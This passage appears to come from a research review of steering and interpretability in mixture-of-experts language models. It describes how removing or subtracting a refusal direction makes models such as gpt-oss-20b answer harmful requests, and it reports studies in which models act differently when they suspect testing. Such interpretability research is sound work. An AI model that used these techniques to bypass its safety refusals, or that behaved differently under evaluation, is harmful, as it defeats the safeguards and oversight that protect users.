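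They acknowledge the subspace effect but haven't measured it. They suggest comparing the banks with the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output, which would require no training. If those neurons did nearly as well, the case for a trained dictionary would be much weaker. The comparison would still be uneven, because there would be 704 neurons to choose from instead of 512 features, and the neurons can have negative activations. They also propose replacing the model's router with one trained to choose among the same 128 banks, to test whether the model's own routing chooses banks better or merely saves training a router.

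The subspace advantage disappears once the layer adds the outputs together. Eight experts have up to 5,632 dimensions between them, twice the width of the stream, so their sum could point in any direction. Bistras and Johnson didn't train a dictionary on the summed output. Their results support using expert identity when reconstructing separate outputs, but don't show that separate outputs are the best of the three positions for a dictionary.

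### Why better reconstruction may not be a better explanation

Explained variance gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a layer's output has one component with a variance of 99 that has no effect on later blocks, and another with a variance of 1 that determines whether the model refuses. A dictionary that captured only the first component would explain 99 percent of the variance but miss the one that determines refusal.

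Separate reconstructions can also fail when added together. If two experts' weighted outputs along some direction are 3 and −2.8, the layer adds 0.2. Reconstructing them as 2.7 and −2.8 recovers 99.5 percent of their combined squared size, but the sum is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Bistras and Johnson scored only the separate outputs and didn't measure how well the banks reproduce the sum, or how much worse the model's predictions would be if the reconstructions replaced the real outputs.

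In practice, a dictionary that reconstructs activations better can preserve the model's behaviour less well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders for the dense Gemma 3 4B with the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons for each token and passing the result through a trained linear correction. Replacing the original block with these corrected neurons changed the model's next-token predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder, even though the transcoder explained more of the variance. Adding further terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly to preserve predictions, which may have given the neurons an advantage.

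Many features also depend on the random initialization. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features on the same layer, only about 9,800 features had a close match in the other run, and roughly 7,600 of those closely followed a single neuron. A label for a feature that doesn't recur may describe one dictionary more than the model. Bistras and Johnson trained their banks with three seeds, so they could run the same check, but they compared only explained variance.

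Dictionaries still find some concepts that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases, found the best feature or neuron for each, and checked whether the passage that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. In dense models, it did for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons, even though the neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model, it did for 20.1 percent of the neurons. They suggest that an MoE model can represent more specific concepts in single neurons because it has so many of them. This partly supports Herbst and colleagues' argument for interpreting experts without a dictionary, but about four out of five phrases still had no matching neuron.

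Reconstruction scores can't show what a feature means or does. To test its meaning, researchers must label the feature and check the label on new text, as Mankash and colleagues did. To test its effect, they must change the feature and observe the model's behaviour, as COAI Research did with its transcoders for gpt-oss-20b. Bistras and Johnson have run neither test on their expert banks.

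## Steering behaviour with added directions

Yap used feature dictionaries to build steering vectors for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acting as an agent that could either act or ask its user for help. Some of the vectors changed the agent's behaviour a great deal. But the study has no dense model as a control, so most of its findings could be due to the experts, the model's recurrent layers, or neither.

### From a probe to a steering vector

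Yap trained nine SAEs, each on the residual stream at a different layer, and chose five traits to steer: autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Each trait had its own pairs of prompts, one written to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it, with 1,520 pairs in total. A linear regression then learned to tell the two versions apart from the SAE's features at the last token. This gives a list $\mathbf{w}$ with one weight per feature. To turn it into something he could add to the residual stream, Yap passed it through the SAE's decoder:

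$$\mathbf{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

The steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the sum of the features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its probe weight. Suppose three features have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and probe weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. Then $\mathbf{v} = (2, 0) + (0, -1) + (0.3, 0.4) = (2.3, -0.6)$. Changing the features inside the SAE would be less flexible, because TopK keeps only the largest few.

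Steering with a probe's weights can change features other than the intended trait. Suppose one feature measures autonomy plus prompt length, and another measures length alone. The best probe for autonomy subtracts the second from the first, so steering with its weights also lowers the length feature. A plain difference in means would not change that feature if the two groups of prompts were equally long on average. Yap did not compare the two methods and lists this as a limitation.

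In dense models, simple difference-in-means vectors steer about as well as vectors from trained probes. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four dense models on 11 tasks, including translation and step-by-step reasoning. At a fixed strength, difference-in-means vectors beat vectors from both kinds of trained probe on two models and lost to vectors from at least one kind on the other two. The SAE and the probe may therefore have added little to Yap's results.

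### How strength changes the effect

Yap tested the vectors in 50 scenarios, each under one unsteered and 35 steered conditions, for 1,800 runs. The agent had five tools, which let it run code, search the web, read a file, write a file or ask the user. The table gives the results of adding the autonomy vector at every token.

| Multiplier | Questions to the user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no tool call |
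|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At multiplier 2, the model nearly stopped asking and made seven times as many other tool calls. The average number of those calls rose by about one standard deviation (Cohen's $d$ = 1.01, 95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). At multiplier 5, the model called no tools. Yap tested no multipliers between 3 and 5, so the collapse starts somewhere in that range.

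The same multiplier can produce different steering strengths because vectors differ in length. The autonomy vector has a length of 10.6 and the deference vector 28.5, so the deference vector at multiplier 1 is nearly as long as the autonomy vector at 3. The two vectors are also added at different layers, where activations may differ in size.

The study hardly measures fluency. Yap treats the share of runs without a tool call as a sign of incoherence, but the unsteered model already makes no call in 38 percent of runs, and a sensible answer in plain text counts the same as gibberish. A broad quality score might also miss damage to narrower tasks. When Hsu and colleagues steered dense models towards one task and tested them on all 11, general instruction following barely suffered, while some narrower tasks got much worse.

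Fixed multipliers also work unevenly in dense models. Hsu and colleagues replaced the constant with a strength computed from each activation:

$$h' = h + (c \cdot [h\;\,1])\,d$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction and $c$ is a learned vector that sets how much of it to add. With the same directions from one type of probe, adjusting the strength this way raised average success by 8 to 21 percentage points. It made little difference for shifting sentiment, where a fixed strength already worked, but raised success at eliciting step-by-step reasoning from 42 to 76 percent. An adjustable strength might help more in an MoE model, where tokens also differ in how easily an added direction changes which experts process them.

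### Five vectors and one axis

All five vectors made the model ask less and act more, whichever trait they were meant to change. Yap concludes that they mostly move the model along a single axis between acting independently and deferring to the user. The table gives Cohen's $d$ for each vector at multiplier 2.

| Vector | Effect on its own trait's measure | Effect on asking no questions | Effect on other tool calls |
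|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Two vectors shifted the measure of their own trait in the wrong direction. The persistence vector shortened runs, and the deference vector made the model less likely to consult the user. The measure of autonomy is also weak, because a run counts as autonomous if the model never asks a question, even if it does nothing. This helps explain why the persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, even though neither reliably increased other tool calls.

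The vectors are nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.086. Yap takes this to mean that several distinct directions lead to the same behaviour. A simpler explanation is that asking was the model's default, accounting for 78 percent of its tool calls, and that any large enough disturbance would disrupt it. A random vector of the same length would test this, but all 35 steered conditions used trait vectors. In dense models, Hsu and colleagues found that random directions at a fixed strength rarely produced a target behaviour. But disrupting a default is easier than producing a specific behaviour, so their result doesn't rule out this explanation.

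The vectors still differed in some of their effects. With the autonomy vector at multiplier 2, 48 percent of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. With the tool-use vector at multiplier 3, 88 percent of tool calls were web searches. A random disturbance would not obviously produce such different mixes of tool calls, so the vectors probably do carry some information about particular kinds of action.

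### Two equally accurate probes with different effects

The risk-calibration and tool-use probes use the same SAE at layer 21. On held-out prompts, their $R^2$ (the share of variation in the labels that a probe predicts) is 0.795 and 0.792 respectively. Their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.017 in the SAE's feature space and −0.065 after projection into the residual stream. The steering vectors are about equally long, but Yap reports that the tool-use vector redirected the model towards other actions, while the risk vector only stopped it from asking.

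Yap's probes were trained to predict which version of a prompt the model had received, not how the model behaved. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that the model's activations distinguish the two versions, but it does not establish Yap's conclusion that the risk direction predicts behaviour without causing it. The risk probe may have learned how a prompt calling for boldness is worded, which need not be what makes the model act boldly.

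The contrast in steering is also less clear than it sounds. Yap reports the risk vector's best effect on other tool calls as 0.00, but the table of effects across traits lists 0.26 at multiplier 2, compared with 0.62 for the tool-use vector. With 50 runs per condition, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

At multiplier 3, the tool-use vector raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 4.00 per run, but $d$ was only 0.39. If Yap calculated $d$ with the usual formula, the steered runs had a standard deviation of about 13 calls. The 50 steered runs made 200 such calls in total, so at least one run must have made more than 45 to produce that standard deviation. A few runs that searched repeatedly may therefore account for much of the increase.

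Accurate probes can also make poor steering vectors in dense models. In the dense Qwen2.5-7B, Hsu and colleagues detected concepts with 92 percent accuracy by reading a single random direction at the best layer (guessing would get about 50 percent). Steering along random directions at a fixed strength succeeded only 32 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for directions from a trained probe. Directions learned by fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern, changing behaviour well but detecting concepts only slightly better than random ones.

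### Steering the prompt but not the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time. Yap added the autonomy vector during one phase or both. At multiplier 2, the vector's effect on other tool calls was 1.01 with both phases steered, 0.61 with only the prompt steered, and 0.02 with only the generated tokens steered. Steering only the generated tokens at multiplier 1 gave an effect of 0.13. Neither of the generation-only effects was statistically significant.

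Yap infers that the model's choice between asking and acting is set while it processes the prompt, and that its recurrent layers carry that choice forward. These Gated DeltaNet layers compress earlier tokens into a running state, so a change made during the prompt could persist in that state.

Other explanations are possible. The model also has ten standard attention layers, which store keys and values computed from the prompt, and steering the prompt changes those too. The null result is imprecise because, with 50 runs, a measured effect of 0.02 is compatible with a true effect of about 0.4. Yap tested generation-only steering only for autonomy. For deference, steering the prompt alone did slightly better than steering everything (0.80 against 0.76). Yap counts this as support, but the difference is far too small to support any conclusion.

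Routing alone probably doesn't make steering ineffective during generation. Zhang and colleagues applied a truthfulness vector only during the first five decoding steps in six MoE models without recurrent layers, and it raised accuracy substantially. They scored the probability of given answers instead of running an agent, so the comparison is loose, but the result makes the recurrent layers or the agent task a more likely cause of ineffective steering than the experts.

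### Which findings could come from routing

The uneven response to the tool-use vector is the best candidate for a routing effect. At multiplier 2, the share of runs without a tool call rose from 38 to 58 percent, then fell to 26 percent at multiplier 3. Yap compares this to a phase transition. Steering could cause such a reversal by changing which experts process each token, and this could also explain the reversal that Goodfire saw in DeepSeek-R1. But Yap recorded no routing decisions. Repeating the runs with each token's original experts held fixed would show whether the reversal depends on changes in routing.

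The collapse at high strength is weaker evidence, because too large a vector can also disrupt a dense model. The single axis between acting and asking is not evidence that the experts are involved, since it may reflect how Alibaba trained the model or how Yap measured its behaviour.

Testing two more models would help separate the causes. Qwen3-30B-A3B has experts but uses standard attention throughout, so a null result for generation-only steering there would count against the recurrent explanation. If a dense model with Gated DeltaNet layers showed the same reversal, that would suggest experts aren't needed to produce it.

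### Truthfulness, facts and test awareness

Zhang and colleagues also steered their six MoE models towards truthful answers. On 200 multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 41.0 percent without steering, 42.2 percent with a standard steering method and 58.6 percent with their method. Their method removes the part of the steering vector that the routers can detect and corrects later routing.

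The 58.6 percent depends on both protecting the routing and computing the vector differently, so it doesn't show that routing had blocked the standard method. With the same protection, a plain difference in means reached only 46.5 percent. The paper tests the protection by itself only for harmful requests.

Their results on facts show that steering can have large side effects. They tried to make each model prefer a false completion to a true one, such as the wrong city for a landmark. The success rate rose from 16.8 percent without steering to 96.3 percent with their method. But on related prompts whose answers should have stayed the same, the models preferred the original answer in only 22.9 percent of cases, down from 85.0 percent without steering. The vector mostly promoted the new answer wherever it could fit, instead of changing one fact.

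Zhang and colleagues suggest that shared experts may help standard steering keep working when routing changes, which would matter for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their evidence is thin. Standard steering raised the score on facts by 23 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one of the six models with shared experts, but by 25 points in Phi-mini, which has none. It didn't improve DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on truthfulness.

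Test awareness, a model's tendency to reason that someone is evaluating it, directly affects safety testing. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, steered it in three dense 32-billion-parameter models by adding a probe's direction to selected feed-forward weights instead of to the activations. In Qwen3-32B, 22.9 percent of answers included reasoning that mentioned a possible test before steering. Steering lowered this share to 6.2 percent or raised it to 44.7 percent, depending on the sign of the added direction. In an MoE model, a similar edit to an expert's weights would act only on tokens routed to that expert.

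The effect on behaviour differed even among these dense models. Suppressing test awareness made Qwen3-32B carry out harmful tasks that named real institutions about twice as often (41.8 percent, up from 20.1), but made QwQ-32B do so less often (28.8 percent, down from 36.2). Both models come from the Qwen team and are the same size. A similar difference between a dense model and an MoE model would be easy to attribute to routing, but could quite possibly have another cause.

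*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steers the same tendency by adding vectors to activations in six dense models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. Both model families also include MoE models, so the same procedure could be run on those for comparison. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) steered reasoning length by changing which experts ran rather than by adding a vector, and shortened the output of four MoE models by a median of 30.4 percent.

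| Study and models | Behaviour | Effect | Cost to fluency or other abilities | Dense control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yap: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Acting without asking | Other tool calls per run from 0.30 to 2.10 | Not measured directly; no tool calls at all at multiplier 5 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: six MoE models | Truthful answers | Accuracy from 41.0% to 42.2% (standard method) or 58.6% (their method) | Not given for this behaviour | No |
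| Zhang and colleagues: six MoE models | Replacing a fact | Success from 16.8% to 28.8% (standard) or 96.3% (theirs) | Related facts intact in 68.8% (standard) or 22.9% (theirs) of cases, from 85.0% | No |
| *Qwen-Scope*: Qwen3-30B-A3B | Repetition, induced to create training examples | Less repetition after training; no steering effect size | Fluency not required | Yes, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B |
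| Abdelnabi and Salem: Qwen3-32B | Mentioning a possible test | From 22.9% to 6.2% or 44.7% | No fluency score in the main results | Dense models only |
| Hsu and colleagues: four dense models | Average of 11 tasks | 47% to 76% success at fixed strength | Narrow tasks can decline sharply | Dense models only |

Only the repetition experiment covers both dense and MoE models, and it gives no effect size for the steering. So none of these studies shows whether the same steering would have had a stronger effect, or done less damage, in a dense model.

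## Whether one direction controls refusal

The evidence from dense models is clearest for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 dense chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that suppressed refusals when removed and induced them when added. Three studies of the MoE model gpt-oss-20b seem to disagree about whether it has such a direction.

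### The claim for dense models

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and it depends on where in the model researchers measure it. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidates and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

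Removing the direction from the residual stream throughout the model tests whether refusal depends on it. With the direction removed, the model answered many of 100 harmful instructions that it had previously refused. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce a refusal, and the model then refused harmless instructions. For example, when asked to list the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

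The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, so other directions may work equally well. They also say the direction they found could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Removing it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics questions mostly stayed within the margin of error.

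Even in dense models, the effect of removing the refusal direction can depend on the system prompt (instructions given before the user's message). After removal, Llama-2 70B answered 62.9 percent of 159 harmful requests without a system prompt, but 4.4 percent with its default one. For Qwen 72B, the figures were 79.2 and 78.0 percent. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the difference. A very low success rate on an MoE model therefore isn't enough to show that its experts preserve refusal.

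### More than one direction, and more than one concept

According to *Minionese* (2026), later work on dense models by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal. Each cone contains every positively weighted combination of its edge directions, so every direction between two edges also controls refusal. This is compatible with the original claim that one direction controls refusal, because several directions can act on the same later computation.

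*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, and those for safety refusals are more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of them still produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing directions has less uniform effects and leaves several components of refusal in place.

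The second complication is that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two token positions in three dense chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first position was the last token of the user's instruction. The second was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the template resembled those for harmless requests it had answered. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore mainly track harmfulness, and those at the end of the template mainly track refusal.

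Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusals, so that test alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". An unsteered model answers "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", as expected if that direction changes the model's assessment of harm. Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", though a refusal might also begin with "No".

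Zhao and colleagues compared refusals only across kinds of harm and found similar directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also included refusals unrelated to safety, which could explain why the two findings seem to conflict. Refusal directions could be similar across harmful requests and still differ from the direction for refusing tasks the model can't do.

Harmfulness and refusal also seem to have separate directions in gpt-oss-20b. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in that model, close to the roughly 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama-2. The low similarity shows that the directions differ, but it doesn't show that they have different effects. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the appended-question test only on dense models. Adding the harm direction flipped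 33 percent of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a better-controlled test.

### Three results on gpt-oss-20b

Marbut and colleagues tested their layer-level vectors by subtracting them on 100 harmful instructions. The table shows how often their three MoE models gave a substantive answer, with each of three system prompts. Its last column estimates how many of the original refusals steering reversed, using

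$$\text{reversed} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}}$$

This assumes that steering didn't turn any of the original answers into refusals.

| Model | System prompt | Answered before | Answered after | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 10% | 94% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Brief instruction to refuse | 0% | 66% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Longer safety guidelines | 0% | 83% | 83% |
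| Mixtral | None | 46% | 92% | 85% |
| Mixtral | Brief instruction to refuse | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| Mixtral | Longer safety guidelines | 6% | 77% | 76% |
| OLMoE | None | 64% | 90% | 72% |
| OLMoE | Brief instruction to refuse | 35% | 94% | 91% |
| OLMoE | Longer safety guidelines | 52% | 93% | 85% |

Steering has similar raw success rates on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b when there is no system prompt. The gpt-oss-20b result is more informative because that model refused nearly every request before steering, while OLMoE refused only about a third. However, a second study seems to contradict the gpt-oss-20b result.

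In an appendix, Reblitz-Richardson tried to stop gpt-oss-20b from refusing by removing each of three directions, and tested the results on requests from varied categories that had not been used to find the directions. Removing the direction computed at the end of the prompt turned 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers. Removing the direction computed at the last token of the model's reasoning turned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning trace stopped refusals in 88 percent of cases, but only because the output became incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal from this model.

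COAI Research reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that one direction in gpt-oss-20b can both suppress and induce refusals. It also reports that steering is "far less effective" with the model's standard chat template. The announcement gives no success rates, so steering with the template could still work most of the time or almost never. It also doesn't specify whether the steering was equally strong with and without the template.

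| | Marbut and colleagues | COAI Research | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Subtracts a vector | Steers towards and away from refusal | Removes a direction |
| Main result | 66 to 94% of harmful requests answered | Strong control, much weaker under the standard template | 4% of refusals coherently reversed |
| Reasoning before the answer | Skipped | Not given | Apparently present |
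| Incoherent output | Not a success | Not given | Not a success |
| Test requests | 100, from a public test set | Not given in detail | Varied categories, number not given |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Not given | Not given |

### Subtraction and removal test different claims

The two studies that report numerical results used different operations. One used subtraction, which moves every activation by the same amount. The other used removal, which sets each activation's component along the direction to zero. Zero isn't necessarily the boundary between refusing and complying, so removal can leave an activation on the refusing side.

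Suppose harmful requests have an average component of 2 along the refusal direction, harmless ones have −4, and the model refuses whenever the component is above −1. Subtracting the difference between the averages, which is 6, moves a typical harmful request from 2 to −4, so the model answers it. Removing the direction instead sets the component to 0 for every request. Because 0 is still above −1, the model would still refuse harmful requests and would start refusing harmless ones too. If the averages were 7 and 1 and the threshold 4, both operations would stop the refusal.

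Something like this may happen in a dense model. When Reblitz-Richardson prevented part of OLMo-3-7B from writing the refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5 percent to zero. Deleting the direction from the activations at a single point instead raised refusals from 62 to 78 percent. With this second method, 33 of 100 responses changed from answers to refusals and 17 changed from refusals to answers, all coherent, while removing random directions changed nothing. The toy example can explain the new refusals, but not the refusals that became answers.

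How thoroughly a method removes the direction also matters. Arditi and colleagues removed it everywhere, so no block could write it back. In his main tests on dense models, Reblitz-Richardson intervened at only one layer, which eliminated refusals in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B but only cut them from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In his appendix, he doesn't specify how he removed the direction from gpt-oss-20b. If he again intervened at only one layer, later blocks could have restored the direction, and we could infer little from the 4 percent about the stronger intervention that Arditi and colleagues used.

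The studies also differ in how they chose the direction. Marbut and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, chose the best of many candidate vectors. Reblitz-Richardson reports only three directions for gpt-oss-20b. The one that stopped most refusals made the output incoherent, so the selection used in the other two studies would have rejected it. Another direction might have stopped refusals and kept the output coherent.

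Both results could be correct because they address different questions. Marbut and colleagues show that a push along one direction is enough to stop most refusals, but not that refusal normally depends on that direction. Reblitz-Richardson's test comes closer to measuring that dependence, but it is inconclusive because the removal may have been incomplete.

Many components can write along the same direction, so the number that contribute to refusal doesn't determine whether removing one direction is enough to eliminate it. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that removal fails in gpt-oss-20b because many parts of the model contribute to refusal, but he finds similarly scattered contributions in OLMo-3, where removing one direction can eliminate refusals.

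Marbut and colleagues also tested only half of the original claim, since they subtracted vectors on harmful requests but didn't add them on harmless ones. The evidence that one direction can induce refusals in an MoE model comes only from COAI Research's announcement.

### Test requests, filters and judges

Differences in the test requests probably explain only a little of the gap. Both studies computed their directions from one set of requests and tested them on another. Reblitz-Richardson's test requests may have been more varied, and a direction can fail on some categories. But he also computed the end-of-prompt direction from varied categories, and it failed almost everywhere, reversing only 4 percent of refusals. If it had worked perfectly in just one of ten equally sized categories, it would have reversed 10 percent.

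Both studies excluded incoherent answers, so that doesn't explain the gap either. Marbut and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort answers into refusals, full responses and non-responses, and counted only full responses as successes. Across the three system prompts, steering gpt-oss-20b produced 81 percent full responses, 9 percent refusals and 10 percent non-responses. Because of this filter, Reblitz-Richardson's 88 percent isn't comparable with these figures.

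GPT-4o, which judged the answers, could have inflated the higher result by being too lenient. In a check against human raters that pooled all the models and interventions, it labelled 408 answers as full responses. The raters agreed on 338 of them but classed 56 as non-responses and 14 as refusals. If the same error rate applied to gpt-oss-20b without a system prompt, 94 successes would shrink to about 78, still nearly twenty times as high as the 4 percent result. This estimate is pessimistic, because GPT-4o also missed 45 answers that the raters considered full responses.

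Judges that match stock phrases would distort the results more. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with human labels for 50 answers from a dense reasoning model. The judge detected only 36 percent of the refusals, because the model often worded its refusals differently. Missed refusals make an intervention look more successful than it was, so they can't explain a result as low as 4 percent if the judge was given only the final answers.

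Numerical precision is an unlikely explanation too. Marbut and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with 4-bit weights. Reblitz-Richardson converted OpenAI's released 4-bit weights to a more precise format, but the conversion couldn't restore information already lost to rounding.

### The chat template and the reasoning trace

By default, gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers. Marbut and colleagues skipped the reasoning because they selected steering vectors by how likely the model was to begin its reply with a refusal, and a reasoning trace doesn't begin like a refusal. Their 94 percent figure therefore comes from running the model in an unusual way. Reblitz-Richardson computed two of his three directions from the reasoning trace, so he evidently let the model reason, at least while collecting activations.

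The reasoning trace influences whether this model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described a benign request as harmful, the model refused in 7 out of 7 cases. When he inserted reasoning that defended a harmful request, it complied in 6 out of 10 cases, and in 5 out of 10 when he repeated the test. The samples are small, so 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 31 to 83 percent. Still, the results show that whether the model refuses isn't always determined before it starts reasoning.

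COAI Research's result on the chat template may also partly reflect the reasoning trace that the standard template normally produces. Its announcement doesn't separate the effect of the template's tokens from that of the reasoning. The tokens alone can affect refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens after the instruction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama-2-7B, from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2-7B. All three are dense models that don't write reasoning traces. If steering works less well on gpt-oss-20b under its standard template, this could be because the template strengthens refusal, as templates do in these dense models.

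### Reasoning traces without experts

Yang and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning from that of experts by studying DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a dense Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered against the refusal direction under different conditions. They also gave the unsteered model a reasoning trace that it had written while steered.

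| Steering during the answer | Reasoning trace | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model's original trace | 0% |
| Yes | The original trace, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | A new trace written under steering | 94% |
| No | The trace written under steering | 48% |

The difference between 39 and 70 percent can't come from routing, because this model has none. An unsteered trace usually contains an argument for refusing, and the model tends to follow it even when steered not to. With the original trace fixed, a direction computed at the end of the trace reversed 43 percent of refusals, little better than the direction computed at the end of the instruction.

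Steering and the new trace also seem to reinforce each other. Steering reversed 39 percent of refusals with the old trace, and the new trace reversed 48 percent without steering. If the two worked independently, together they would reverse about 68 percent:

$$1 - (1-0.39)(1-0.48) \approx 0.68$$

The actual figure was 94 percent. The comparison is approximate because Yang and colleagues report the highest rate they found in each steered condition, which favours conditions where the rate varies more. Their classifier also makes errors. It agreed with human labels on 86 percent of a separate set of 50 answers. Neither problem is likely to reverse the order of the conditions.

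Reasoning could therefore plausibly explain why steering works less well on gpt-oss-20b under normal conditions, but it can't easily explain a success rate of 4 percent. If Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction while the model wrote its reasoning, the closest dense condition is the one with a new trace, where steering reversed 94 percent. If he removed it only after the reasoning was complete, the closest condition is the one with a fixed trace, where steering still reversed 39 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because Yang and colleagues subtracted a vector while Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction, and the two models learned to refuse in different ways. But a gap this large suggests that the operation or the choice of direction also matters.

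Changed routing could also contribute, since it seemed to block much of the steering effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Mixtral. But subtraction can change routing too, and it worked on gpt-oss-20b without any routing correction. None of the three gpt-oss-20b studies reports repeating its intervention with the original choice of experts held fixed.

### How to resolve the disagreement

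One experiment on gpt-oss-20b could test most of these explanations. It would compare subtracting one direction with removing it completely, using the same set of refused requests. For each operation, the model would answer without a reasoning trace, with its original trace held fixed, and with a new trace written during the intervention. The template, judge and definition of coherence would stay the same throughout.

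If subtraction worked and removal failed even without a reasoning trace, the difference between the two operations would be the main cause of the disagreement. If both worked without a trace and failed with the original one, reasoning would be the better explanation. If removal worked in every condition, Reblitz-Richardson's result would probably be due to the directions he chose or to incomplete removal. Repeating the failed tests with each token's original experts held fixed would then show whether routing contributed to the failures.

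## Which components produce a refusal

Steering along a direction that controls refusal doesn't reveal which blocks, or how many, produce that direction. In an MoE model, the candidates are the attention blocks, the routed experts and any shared experts. Marbut and colleagues looked for refusal in single experts and found much, but not all, of the signal there. A study of another model, Sarvam-30B, traced refusals to an MoE block near the output and found that an attention block works against refusal. Neither study switched experts off to see whether refusals stopped.

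### Steering vectors from single experts

Marbut and colleagues compared their layer-level vectors with vectors from individual experts. They forced the router to send every token to one expert, averaged that expert's output separately over harmful and harmless prompts, and took the difference. For each token, they then scaled this vector by the router's probability for that expert and subtracted it from the MoE block's output. In another version, they subtracted the vectors of all the experts the router selected in one layer.

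They searched for the best vector in two ways. The fixed-location search used only the layer and token position where the layer-level vector had worked best. The free-location search also covered other layers and positions, but for single experts it considered only those that the router used either noticeably more often or noticeably less often on harmful prompts. Averaged over three models and three system prompts, a single expert's vector reached 78 percent of the layer-level success rate with a free location and 54 percent with a fixed one. For all selected experts together, the figures were 78 and 61 percent.

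Part of this gap probably comes from the size of the search, because the best of many candidates tends to beat the best of a few. The fixed location also favors the layer-level vector, which includes everything earlier blocks have written. There is no particular reason to expect the experts in that one layer to be the best source of a refusal vector.

These vectors show what information an expert's output contains, but not whether the expert causes refusals. When researchers force an expert to process harmful prompts, its input already carries a harm signal from earlier blocks, and its output usually reflects that signal. A vector from that expert could therefore steer the model well even if the router never selects the expert for harmful prompts. To find out whether the expert causes refusals, researchers would have to remove its contribution and check whether the model still refuses.

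Marbut and colleagues also added together vectors from two experts in gpt-oss-20b. If each expert held part of a shared refusal signal, two vectors should have worked better than one. Instead, the success rate was 5 percent or less with every system prompt. They suspect that simple addition was too crude, so the result doesn't rule out a shared signal.

### Subtracting the baseline

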